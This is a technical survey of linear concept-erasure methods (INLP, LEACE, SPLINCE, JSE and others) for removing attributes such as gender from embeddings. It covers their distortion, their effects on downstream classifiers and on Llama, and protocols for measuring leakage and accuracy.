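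The proof uses a shear, a linear map that slants the space, as when a square becomes a parallelogram. A shear is invertible, so it loses no information, and every linear predictor has an exact counterpart after the shear. But in a Gaussian example, a shear raises the number of rounds from one to two. In a version with two outputs, it raises the number of deleted dimensions from two to all four.

In the two-coordinate example, whitening makes Σ the identity matrix, so the weights equal Cov(x, z) and INLP stops after one round. If the whitening is undone, INLP needs a second round again. The result also holds under ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. A stronger penalty turns the weights toward the direction of Cov(x, z), but they align with it only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

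The rank of Cov(x, z) is safer to report. It is the smallest number of directions one must delete to guard z, and no invertible linear map changes it.

### When the smallest kernel is the whole space

The column space is small only if z has few components. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, consider a case where z is a long vector. They wanted to know what a model learns from full medical records beyond the data experts look at, such as a selected list of psychiatric codes. One approach is to erase the representation of the expert data (z) from the representation of the full records.

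If Cov(x, z) has rank d, its columns span all d dimensions, and the only guarding projection sends every vector to zero. This is true even if the correlation in every direction is only 0.01.

Tello Ayala and colleagues illustrate this with four independent factors whose copies in the expert data have correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 with the originals. Exact erasure deletes all four factors completely, even though for the last two, the copy explains only 9% of each factor's variance. Subtracting from each factor only the part its copy predicts would preserve 91% of the variance in those two, but that requires knowing z for every input, and a projection uses only x.

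The problem is worse with estimated covariances, which are almost never exactly zero. If z has at least as many components as x, the cross-covariance matrix estimated from a large enough sample will nearly always have full rank, even if most of the true covariances are zero. This matters when erasing one embedding from another, but not when erasing gender or a language label with three values.

Their solution is to whiten both sets of vectors, pair up directions in x and z by correlation, and delete only the pairs whose correlation is above a threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 deletes the first two factors and leaves the others untouched. However, a linear predictor can still recover some of z.

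They tested the method on predicting which patients would stop taking antidepressants. At three hospitals that had supplied no training data, adding what remained of the full records to the psychiatric codes raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.613, from 0.574 to 0.605, and from 0.555 to 0.578. A model trained on the full records alone performed similarly.

### Probes that pick up task features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma object that a concept probe can put weight on task features. They base this on a proof about classifiers that maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest points.

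One round of deletion can destroy most of the task signal without fully hiding the concept. Suppose the sign of the horizontal coordinate determines z and the sign of the vertical coordinate determines y. Most points lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few lie at (4, −1) or (−4, 1). The horizontal axis separates the two values of z with a margin of 1, but the diagonal (1, 1) separates them with a margin of about 1.4, so the classifier uses the diagonal. Deleting the diagonal moves both large groups to the origin, so y can no longer be read from them. The two small groups stay on opposite sides of the origin, so z can still be read from them.

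Kumar and colleagues warn that further rounds of deletion can destroy every task feature, and their experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets support this. Using class means instead of a probe prevents unnecessary rounds, but it doesn't prevent the loss that comes from the correlation between the concept and the task.

### Giving up some guardedness

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, try to delete only the concept's own features and drop the requirement of guardedness. Their method, JSE, assumes that the concept and the task occupy perpendicular subspaces. It fits two logistic regressions together, one to predict z and one to predict y, and forces their weights to be perpendicular. It then sets the task direction aside and refits, repeating until it finds no more task directions.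 It deletes the resulting concept direction only if that direction predicts z better than chance and better than it predicts y. It then restarts the search to find another concept direction.

They tested JSE on artificial data with 20 coordinates. One coordinate determined the concept label and another determined the task label, both with some noise. These two coordinates had correlation ρ in the training data and were uncorrelated in the test data. The table gives task accuracy on the test data.

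| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.7% | 83.4% | 81.9% |
| JSE | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| RLACE | 83.6% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| LEACE | 83.8% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| INLP | 83.7% | 66.5% | 55.9% |

INLP removes the task coordinate because that coordinate predicts the concept through their correlation. More training data made this worse, since a larger sample makes the correlation easier to detect. RLACE and LEACE delete a mixture of the two coordinates, leaving roughly the task coordinate minus a multiple of the concept coordinate, which predicts the task poorly once the correlation is gone. At ρ = 0.8, task accuracy after LEACE was about 92% on test cases where the task and concept labels differed, but about 56% where they matched.

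JSE does well because it keeps the whole task coordinate, but this also means the concept can still be predicted. At ρ = 0.8, that coordinate alone would give the correct concept label in about three out of four training cases. JSE therefore suits users who want a classifier to stop relying on a misleading feature, but not those who need to hide the concept.

On real data, JSE's advantage over LEACE depended on the dataset. In bird photographs where 90% of the training images had a matching background, JSE reached 90.4% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 86.7% without an edit and 78.5% with LEACE. For BERT vectors of sentence pairs, JSE and LEACE tied at about 80%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the concept and task subspaces overlapped in those vectors, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are perpendicular.

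In 2021, Dev, Li and colleagues proposed a gentler edit called OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification). It makes a gender direction and an occupation direction perpendicular by rotating vectors within the plane that contains both. This weakens the association between gender and occupation without deleting either, so words such as "he" and "she" keep their gender information, and a probe can still predict gender from the edited vectors.

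Shao and colleagues tried a partial projection, which mixes the projection P with the identity matrix I:

λP + (1 − λ)I.

With an orthogonal projection, this multiplies the components along the concept directions by 1 − λ and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. When they applied it to biographies with a frozen profession classifier, both gender and profession accuracy fell as λ increased. Above λ = 0.4, profession accuracy fell much faster with INLP's projection than with SAL's.

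For any λ below 1, the partial projection is invertible, as Shao and colleagues note. A refitted probe or task readout can scale the concept directions back up, so neither loses any information. The trade-off therefore exists only for readouts that cannot fully adjust, such as frozen ones or those trained with a penalty on large weights.

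## Choosing where the edited vectors land

A projection deletes the directions in its kernel and puts the edited vectors in its range, and projections with the same kernel can have different ranges. The choice of range doesn't affect the predictions of a readout refitted without regularization. It does matter when something downstream can't fully adjust, such as a frozen classifier, the later layers of a language model, or a readout trained with a penalty on large weights. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE can all delete exactly the column space of Cov(x, z), in which case they differ only in their range.

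### Three ways to move a point along one line

Take a single concept with covariance vector s = Cov(x, z), and suppose that x has mean zero. Every projection that deletes the direction s and nothing else has the form

Px = x − (g·x)s, with g·s = 1.

The edit moves each point x parallel to s by subtracting (g·x)s. The condition g·s = 1 guarantees the erasure, because Cov(Px, z) = s − (g·s)s = 0. This condition fixes only the component of g along s, so choosing the range of P means choosing the component orthogonal to s.

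SAL applies the orthogonal projection x − UUᵀx, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the column space of Cov(x, z). With one concept, g = s/|s|², so the distance the edit moves x depends only on the size of x's component along s. *LEACE* shows that for a two-valued concept this is the same edit as mean projection, an earlier method that projects out the difference between the class means.

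LEACE computes x − W⁻¹QWx, in three steps:

1. W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the vectors, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Afterwards they have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Q projects the whitened vector orthogonally onto the column space of W·Cov(x, z), which isolates the part that covaries with the concept.
3. W⁻¹ returns that part to the original scale, and the edit subtracts it from x.

For one concept, this simplifies to g·x = ẑ/Var(ẑ), where ẑ is again the best linear prediction of z from x. So LEACE moves each point by an amount proportional to ẑ.

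SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier draft) adds the condition that erasing z must not change t = Cov(x, y), the covariance of x with a chosen task label y. Since Cov(Px, y) = Pt, the projection must satisfy Pt = t, which requires g·t = 0. Holstege and colleagues prove that exactly one of the projections that erase z and preserve t has the least distortion.

The steps are the same as in LEACE, but the projection in the whitened space is now oblique. Let A = W·Cov(x, z), and let M be the orthogonal projection that removes the directions in W·Cov(x, y). SPLINCE replaces Q with

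A(AᵀMA)⁻¹AᵀM.

If M is the identity matrix, this is Q again. For one concept and one task, it gives

g·x = (ẑ − cŷ)/Var(ẑ − cŷ), with c = Cov(ŷ, ẑ)/Var(ŷ).

SPLINCE therefore moves a point according to the part of ẑ that the task prediction ŷ does not account for. If ŷ and ẑ are uncorrelated, c = 0 and SPLINCE is identical to LEACE. If s and t are parallel, SPLINCE has no solution, because no projection can both delete and keep the same direction.

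### How far the vectors move

The formula for Px gives the distortion directly. The edit moves x by (g·x)s, so the mean squared distance is |s|² times the variance of g·x, or |s|²·gᵀΣg. Substituting each choice of g gives:

- orthogonal projection: sᵀΣs/|s|²
- LEACE: |s|²/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)
- SPLINCE: the LEACE distortion divided by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between ŷ and ẑ

LEACE has the smallest distortion possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

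1 = (g·s)² ≤ (gᵀΣg)(sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

so gᵀΣg cannot be smaller than 1/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), and LEACE attains that value. *LEACE* proves the general version for any number of concept components.

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of its range, but that range is always the subspace perpendicular to s, and another subspace may pass closer to the data. The usual argument for orthogonal projections, which Shao and colleagues give for SAL, is that they change the vectors as little as possible, but this holds only among projections onto the same subspace.

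Suppose that x has two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and that only the first covaries with the concept, so s = (0.4, 0). The orthogonal projection sets coordinate 1 to zero, which gives a distortion of 1. LEACE replaces coordinate 1 with its best linear prediction from coordinate 2, which is 0.8 times coordinate 2. Its distortion is the variance of the prediction error, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

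In a plot, the data form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. The orthogonal projection flattens the cloud onto the vertical axis, which cuts across it at an angle. LEACE flattens it onto the line x₁ = 0.8x₂, which runs nearly lengthwise through the cloud.

Now suppose the task is to recover the original coordinate 1, so that t = (1, 0.8). SPLINCE replaces coordinate 1 with 1.25 times coordinate 2.

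| | Orthogonal | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coordinate 1 | 0 | 0.8x₂ | 1.25x₂ |
| Distortion | 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Covariance of new and old coordinate 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| R² of a refitted readout | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Sum of squared weights it needs | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

A frozen readout of coordinate 1 outputs a constant after the orthogonal projection but keeps a signal after LEACE or SPLINCE. A refitted readout does equally well in all three cases, because everything it can use is in coordinate 2. SPLINCE preserves the covariance in full by stretching what remains, even though 36% of the explained variance is gone.

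*LEACE* gives a similar example in which coordinate 1 and the concept are independent and coordinate 2 is their sum. Deleting coordinate 2 with an orthogonal projection causes a distortion of 2. Replacing it with a copy of coordinate 1 also hides the concept but causes a distortion of only 1. This replacement is the projection from (a, b) to (a, a) used as the first example of an oblique projection.

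### When the difference is large

The orthogonal projection matches LEACE only if s lies along a principal axis of the data, one of the perpendicular directions in which the coordinates are uncorrelated. This is always true for white data, which has the same variance in every direction. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove the match on white data for a common technique in generative models, which deletes a concept by projecting out the difference between the average internal vectors with and without it. They also show that doubling the distance LEACE moves each point reverses the sign of the data's covariance with the concept, which swaps the concept instead of erasing it.

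For other data, the ratio of the two distortions can be as high as (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. This limit comes from the Kantorovich inequality. The two-coordinate example has κ = 9 and reaches its limit of 2.8. At κ = 1,000 the limit is about 250. The ratio reaches the limit only when s lies midway between the directions of highest and lowest variance, so it should typically be smaller.

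SAL needs only Cov(x, z) from the data, whereas LEACE also needs the inverse of Σ, a 768-by-768 matrix for BERT. A poor estimate of Σ makes the distortion larger than necessary, but it doesn't weaken the erasure. This is because any g with g·s = 1 removes the covariance, and the LEACE formula satisfies that condition even with the wrong Σ.

LEACE preserves the mean vector μ by subtracting it before projecting and adding it back afterwards. An orthogonal projection without centering shifts the mean, which adds (s·μ)²/|s|² to the distortion. Changing the readout's constant term can offset this shift, but only if the readout is refitted rather than frozen.

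### The effect on frozen readouts

Distortion matters in practice when a frozen linear readout w·x uses the edited vectors. The edit changes the readout's output by (w·s)(g·x), so the output stays the same if w is perpendicular to s. Otherwise, the mean squared change is (w·s)² times the variance of g·x. LEACE makes that variance as small as possible, so no other projection that hides the concept produces a smaller mean squared change in the output of any frozen linear readout.

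This is a strong reason to use LEACE when nobody knows which properties later users will need. SPLINCE changes the output of every affected readout by 1/(1 − r²) times as much as LEACE does in mean square, which is 1.6 times as much at r = 0.6 and 5.3 times at r = 0.9. In the two-coordinate example, SPLINCE would move the vectors farther than the orthogonal projection does for any task with r above 0.8.

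But the edit that changes the output least doesn't always give the best predictions. The original readout may have relied on the concept, and a user may want that part of its output to change. A user might also accept larger changes elsewhere to protect one important task.

For a frozen least-squares readout of y, SPLINCE offers less than its guarantee suggests. After LEACE, the readout outputs ŷ − bẑ, the best predictor of y that survives the erasure. After SPLINCE, it outputs

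(ŷ − bẑ)/(1 − r²).

This is the same prediction multiplied by a constant, so it ranks inputs in the same order. If the cutoff between two classes is at the average output, each input's class is also unchanged. The prediction's covariance with y returns to its original value, but its error in reproducing ŷ is larger. In the example, the readout of coordinate 1 has a mean squared error of 0.36 after LEACE and 0.56 after SPLINCE.

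Other frozen readouts can gain more from SPLINCE. A classifier trained with a different loss, or a language model's output layer, usually weights the coordinates differently from a least-squares readout. SPLINCE and LEACE can then produce different rankings, and we can't tell from theory alone which is better.

### Refitting with a penalty

Holstege and colleagues first compared the three methods on classifiers that they refitted with a penalty on squared weights. In one test, the task was to tell whether a short biography described a professor, and the concept was whether the person was male. In the other, the task was to detect toxic comments, and the concept was the comment's language (English, German or French). They used a fine-tuned BERT for the biographies and a fine-tuned multilingual embedding model, E5, for the comments.

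In both tests they varied how strongly the concept and the task were correlated in the training data, for example by changing the share of biographies in which being a professor matched being male. The test data had no such correlation. They chose the strength of the penalty using separate validation data and repeated the whole procedure, including fine-tuning, three times for the biographies and five times for the comments.

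As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE pulled ahead of SAL and LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of task and concept that the classifier handles worst, such as female professors. A low score suggests that the classifier relies on a correlation that no longer holds.

SPLINCE cannot have preserved more information than the other two methods here, because all three have the same kernel. The gain must come from the penalty, which for the same prediction is smallest after SPLINCE, as the last row of the two-coordinate table shows. Tuning the penalty can compensate for an edit that shrinks every direction equally, but not for one that shrinks mainly the task direction.

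That also explains why the gap widened with the correlation. When the labels are more strongly correlated, s and t usually become more aligned, so deleting s removes more of t. In the biographies, SAL and LEACE removed a significant part of t as the correlation rose, while SPLINCE kept all of it. Refitting with a very weak penalty should give most of the benefit without SPLINCE, but it leads to overfitting when data are scarce.

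### Stereotypes and facts in Llama

Holstege and colleagues then edited the last layer of three of Meta's Llama language models, without retraining the models. The prompts were unfinished sentences about people in various professions, such as a plumber who wanted something. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which measures what the word itself implies about gender and is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers aimed to erase the stereotype score and keep the factual one.

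For each prompt, they computed the log-odds of "he" against "she" as the next word, then used linear regression to predict it from both scores. The table shows the resulting odds ratios. A ratio of 3.59 means that raising the score by one unit, with the other score held fixed, multiplies the odds of "he" by 3.59, while a ratio of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
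|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect. SAL also removed much of the factual effect, LEACE kept more of it, and SPLINCE kept the most, with a statistically significant advantage over LEACE in every model. Because SAL and LEACE delete the same direction, the difference between their results shows how much the range can matter.

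### Does a larger coefficient count as preservation?

SPLINCE raised the factual odds ratio by more than half in both Llama 2 models. Holstege and colleagues describe the factual effect as increased or preserved, but whether an increase counts as success depends on what one wanted to preserve.

The increase follows largely from the conditions SPLINCE imposes. The log-odds of "he" against "she" are a weighted sum of the last layer's coordinates (apart from any normalization after the edit), so they behave like a frozen linear readout. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between these log-odds and the factual score. If the factual and stereotype scores are correlated, some of that covariance comes indirectly through the stereotype score in the original model. Once the edit removes the log-odds' covariance with the stereotype score, the factual coefficient has to account for all of the preserved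 covariance.

For example, suppose both scores have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the log-odds are the stereotype score plus twice the factual score. The covariance of the log-odds with the factual score is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. SPLINCE keeps this covariance at 2.3 and reduces the covariance with the stereotype score to zero. The only combination of the two scores that meets both conditions is 2.53 times the factual score minus 0.76 times the stereotype score.

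The negative coefficient means that, among professions with the same factual score, the edited model in this example favors "he" less for the more stereotypically male ones. Guardedness requires zero covariance with the stereotype score, but the stereotype coefficient can be nonzero. With any edit that achieves guardedness, this coefficient is negative if the two scores are positively correlated and the factual coefficient stays positive. The Llama results fit this pattern, since all nine stereotype ratios are below 1 after editing.

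SPLINCE preserves a covariance, but the model's behavior can still change. In both Llama 2 models, LEACE stayed closer than SPLINCE to the original factual coefficient, with 12.14 against an original of 15.71 and 16.32 against 20.20. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE came closer, but its ratio of 13.43 was still well below the original 19.02. The covariance argument doesn't explain that drop. The edit may have preserved the covariance less exactly on the prompts used for the regression, or normalization may have changed it.

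A larger ratio could be an improvement if the original model relied too little on factual gender, but the regression cannot show this because it measures how strongly the output responds to a score, not how often the model produces the right pronoun.

### Accuracy on pronouns, and a look at the pixels

The prompts in Winobias do have right answers. Each prompt mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to name the profession the pronoun refers to. In one, a mechanic gives a clerk a present because "he" won the lottery, so the answer is the mechanic. This prompt is pro-stereotypical because people tend to think of mechanics as men. In anti-stereotypical prompts, the pronoun goes against the stereotype.

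Holstege and colleagues erased the label for whether a prompt was pro-stereotypical and used SPLINCE to preserve the covariance with the correct answer, which could be any of 40 professions. On a test set with equal numbers of pro- and anti-stereotypical prompts, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than SAL and LEACE in two of the three Llama models. The improvement was especially large on anti-stereotypical prompts. This is better evidence of a useful effect than the larger coefficients, but the advantage isn't reliable, because SPLINCE didn't beat the other methods in the third model.

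A final experiment shows the stretching in images by applying the edits directly to the pixels of 10,000 celebrity photographs. The edits erased whether the person was smiling and preserved whether the person wore glasses. The photographs were chosen so that the two labels matched in 90% of cases. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them, exaggerating the difference.

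Each edit moves a vector only along s, so it can only add or subtract a multiple of one image, the average smiling face minus the average unsmiling one. Because of the 90% match, that image also contains traces of glasses. SPLINCE adjusts how much of the image to add or subtract so that the glasses signal stays at full strength for a linear readout.

### Where SPLINCE can fail

Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the task covariance helps. They chose to preserve it because it seemed closely related to task performance, and they note that the same method can preserve any other direction that differs from the concept's covariance vector. For a frozen readout, the weights the network uses might be a better guide to which direction to preserve than the covariance with a label.

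They also warn that SPLINCE puts preserving the task covariance ahead of limiting distortion, so it can change the vectors a lot. The factor 1/(1 − r²) shows when to expect this. If two evenly split yes-or-no labels match in 90% of cases, their correlation is 0.8. If r is about the same, SPLINCE has about 2.8 times the distortion of LEACE. The factor is largest when the concept and task overlap most, which is also when users have the most reason to try SPLINCE.

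SPLINCE sometimes fails on the middle layers of a language model. A likely reason is that it protects only y, while later layers use many other properties. SPLINCE changes every other affected linear readout more than LEACE would, and later nonlinear steps may amplify those changes. Holstege and colleagues suggest adapting the method to preserve the directions a model uses in its middle layers, but this requires finding those directions first.

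Projections in general can have side effects on unlisted properties. *WRING Out the Bias* (Gerych et al., 2026) reports that projecting a concept out of the embeddings of vision-language models, which represent images and text in one space, can strengthen biases involving concepts that nobody considered. The paper proposes rotating the embeddings within a relevant subspace instead, so that their relation to other concepts changes as little as possible. But a fixed rotation is invertible, so a refitted probe can still recover the concept.

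## Measuring the loss in classifiers and search built on embeddings

The formulas in the earlier sections predict what a linear readout will lose. Measuring the loss directly requires an eraser, a few classifiers and some held-out data, but the result depends heavily on the test set. In one collection of celebrity photographs, the same edit lowers accuracy by about 5 points or about 29, depending only on how common each kind of image is in the test set.

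### A measurement protocol

1. Split the data into four parts: one to fit the eraser, one to train probes and readouts, one to choose settings, and one to test.
2. Train a readout for the task on the original vectors and score it on the test part.
3. Fit the eraser on its own part, then apply it unchanged to the others.
4. Train new probes for the concept on the edited vectors, and compare them with a constant guess.
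5. Score the task with the frozen readout from step 2 and with a readout refitted on the edited vectors.
6. Do the same for other labeled properties, and repeat the test with a random deletion of the same size.

The eraser needs separate data from the probe's training data because LEACE makes the covariance between the representation and the concept exactly zero in the sample used to fit it. A linear probe trained on that same sample can learn only a constant, so it scores at chance on the test part even if the concept is still readable in new data. A probe trained on fresh data can detect whether the concept is still readable.

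The frozen score measures how the edit affects a system already in use, and the refitted score measures how well a linear readout can still do the task after refitting. If the readout penalizes large weights, the strength of that penalty should be retuned after the edit, because otherwise the comparison partly measures how well the old penalty suits the new vectors.

### Leakage and surgicality

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) gives current definitions of both measures. Leakage is the accuracy of a new probe on the edited vectors minus the share of the most common class. The probe is a small neural network, so it also detects nonlinear traces of the concept. Surgicality is the change in a probe's accuracy on control concepts, which are properties the edit should leave alone.

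Accuracy is a poor measure of leakage for rare concepts. If only 2% of examples have the property, always answering "no" is 98% accurate, and a probe can match that score and still rank most positives above most negatives. A balanced test sample or AUROC avoids the problem. Avitan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that probes of the kind tested can't recover the concept.

An eraser can reach zero leakage by destroying all the information in a representation, so Avitan and colleagues compare methods under a fixed limit on damage, such as one point of accuracy on the controls. They also report how often each method stays within the limit, which matters because an average over only the successful cases favors a method that succeeds only on easy ones. However, they choose each method's stopping point using its test scores, which makes iterative methods look somewhat better than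 they would in use. Using validation data instead would avoid this bias.

The choice of controls determines which kind of damage the test can detect. For each facial attribute they erased, Avitan and colleagues used two sets of controls: the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For the attribute "male", the first set included wearing lipstick, which had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with it. Damage to the least correlated attributes suggests crowding, while damage to the most correlated ones can come from crowding or the correlation itself.

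Measuring a small difference in accuracy requires a large test set. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points with 2,400 test examples and 2.3 points with 300. Scoring both versions on the same examples reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy, because most of their predictions are the same.

### Comparing with a random deletion

Deleting any direction from an embedding loses some information. To find out how much of the damage is specific to the concept, one can compare it with the average damage from deleting many random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

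A linear readout refitted on white data loses the part of its direction that lies in the deleted subspace. A random subspace of k out of d dimensions contains, on average, k/d of that direction's squared length, so deleting a random 17-dimensional subspace from BERT's 768 dimensions should remove about 2% of R².

Each method needs its own random control that deletes the same number of dimensions. In the part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, INLP deleted 360 dimensions, LEACE deleted 17, and the random baseline deleted 18. That baseline suits LEACE but is of little use for judging INLP, because deleting 360 random dimensions would by itself remove about 47% of a readout's R² on white data.

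Removing a random subspace of equal rank is still a lenient control, because a concept's direction often carries far more variance than a random direction. Shuffling the concept labels before fitting the eraser gives a stricter control. The covariance between the vectors and the shuffled labels is only sampling noise, but that noise is largest along the directions where the vectors vary most, so the eraser tends to delete high-variance directions.

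### Why the test set matters

Suppose most blond people in the training photographs are women. A classifier for hair color can then gain accuracy by using signs of a person's sex. If the test photographs have the same pattern, erasing sex from the representation lowers accuracy even if all the information about hair color remains. The drop measures the loss of a shortcut, and many users erase concepts to remove such shortcuts.

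A decorrelated test set contains equal numbers of every combination of task label and concept label, so using the concept as a shortcut does not raise accuracy. Worst-group accuracy then shows whether a classifier with good average accuracy does badly on one of these combinations. Holstege and colleagues used such test sets for the SPLINCE comparisons in the previous section.

Holstege and colleagues' tests of JSE show how much the choice matters. In their training photographs, sex predicted whether a person was blond 90% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a hair color classifier before erasing sex and after erasing it and refitting the classifier. The last row is calculated from the group accuracies, assuming that 90% of test images come from the two combinations of sex and hair color that were common in training.

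| Test images | No edit | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| First common combination | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| Second common combination | 96.2% | 63.2% |
| First rare combination | 68.9% | 85.5% |
| Second rare combination | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Worst group | 55.3% | 59.6% |
| Average, all combinations equally common | 78.9% | 73.5% |
| Average, mixed as in training | 92.4% | 63.8% |

On the balanced test set, average accuracy falls by 5 points while worst-group accuracy rises by 4. On a test set that resembles the training data, accuracy would fall by 29 points.

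The groups that did best before the edit do worst after it, so the higher worst-group score doesn't mean that the classifier now ignores sex. As in the AUROC forecast, guardedness lowers the scores of the mostly blond sex and raises those of the other sex, which hurts exactly the common combinations of sex and hair color. The worst-group score alone doesn't show this reversal, so it is worth reporting results for every group.

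Results differed on other datasets with the same training correlation. On bird photographs, where the removed concept was the background, LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 61.1% and also lowered average accuracy. On sentence pairs, where the removed concept was a pair of added exclamation marks, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 67.6% and average accuracy from 74.3% to 79.8%. With no correlation in the training data, LEACE changed average accuracy by less than 0.15 points in all three datasets, so the large changes come from the correlation rather than from crowding.

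Holstege and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to use them as a shortcut. They then applied erasers fitted on data that included pairs with and without the marks. Any fall in accuracy must therefore come from removing task features. Only JSE caused no loss, and the damage from the other methods grew with the correlation in the data used to fit them.

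Removing a shortcut can also raise average accuracy. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) colored the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that color correlated with digit at 0.8 in the training data and not at all in the test data. Erasing color with a nonlinear method raised accuracy at classifying the digits from 79.9% to 87.1%.

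Finding the shortcut without relying on the biased labels may also help. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which is unrelated to SPLINCE, described each image as a combination of named concepts and deleted those for land backgrounds, such as "bamboo". In photos taken on land, accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds and fell only from 98% to 97% for landbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) used text descriptions to identify which learned concepts represented backgrounds, and reports that removing them improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. Both papers used a different image model from Holstege and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable with LEACE's. The first also gives no accuracies for birds on water, where a reversal like the one above could occur.

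Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward. In Holstege and colleagues' artificial data, all four groups were equally hard when the labels were uncorrelated, and each averaged 83.6–83.9% accuracy without any edit. The worst-group score averaged 81.9%, because the lowest of four noisy scores tends to fall below their common mean. The bias grows as groups get smaller, so a comparison of two edits should use the same test examples for both.

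### When accuracy falls without any loss of information

A drop in accuracy doesn't show that information was lost, even when the test set is balanced. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example in which accuracy drops even though the deleted feature is completely redundant.

Suppose that y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and that a third feature is s = x₁ + 1.5x₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the learned model is 2x₁, which ignores x₂. With s, the model puts a weight of 1 on x₁ and 1 on s, which equals 2x₁ + 1.5x₂. The second model is closer to the true function because s happens to include x₂ with the right sign, which the training example could not reveal. If s had been x₁ −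 1.5x₂, the model would have been 2x₁ − 1.5x₂, and deleting s would have helped.

This happens when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, which is common with embeddings. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the labels in both training and test data doesn't rule it out. Refitting with more training data is one way to check, because a loss of this kind should shrink, while a loss caused by missing information remains.

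They also found that deleting one shortcut can strengthen another. In a network that predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, removing the concept of hair color made the predictions more sensitive to earrings. A list of control concepts should therefore include other likely shortcuts as well as properties one wants to keep.

### Gender and profession in biographies

The 2023 experiment in *LEACE* is useful for comparing frozen and refitted readouts. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured how well a logistic regression predicted each person's profession. They also measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men in each profession. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses the classifier recognizes as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. To combine the professions, they squared the gaps, averaged them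 and took the square root.

| | Original vectors | LEACE, frozen readout | LEACE, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

With the frozen readout, the edit lowered accuracy by 2 points and narrowed the gap by more than half. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the readout recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

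The gap can return because guardedness only equalizes average scores over all women and all men. Suppose that 10% of women and 1% of men are nurses, and that the average nurse score is 2 for female nurses and 1 for male nurses. If the other women average −0.21 and the other men average 0, the overall average is 0.01 for both sexes. The small difference among the many people who aren't nurses cancels the large one among the few who are, so the readout satisfies guardedness even though it identifies female nurses more easily than male nurses.

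Some features that survive the edit, such as typical phrases, probably help to identify a profession but are more common among the sex that dominates it. A refitted readout, unlike a frozen one, can give these features more weight. This improves accuracy on typical members of the profession but widens the gap between the sexes, so refitting brings back part of the gap along with the accuracy.

The refitted classifier in this experiment reduced the gap by only a fifth, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Anyone who erases gender to make a classifier fairer should therefore measure the gap again after every refit.

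### Search and clustering

Search ranks documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query vector, and it has no readout to refit after erasure. A direction with high variance therefore strongly influences the ranking, whether or not it is relevant. Erasing an irrelevant direction can improve search, even though erasure can only remove linear information.

Suppose each document's vector has length 1, with a language coordinate of 0.6 or −0.6 and a content part of length 0.8. A German document and its French translation have the same content, so their dot product is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Two German documents with unrelated content have a dot product of 0.36, so search ranks the unrelated document above the translation. Deleting the language coordinate changes the scores to 0.64 for the translation and 0 for the unrelated document.

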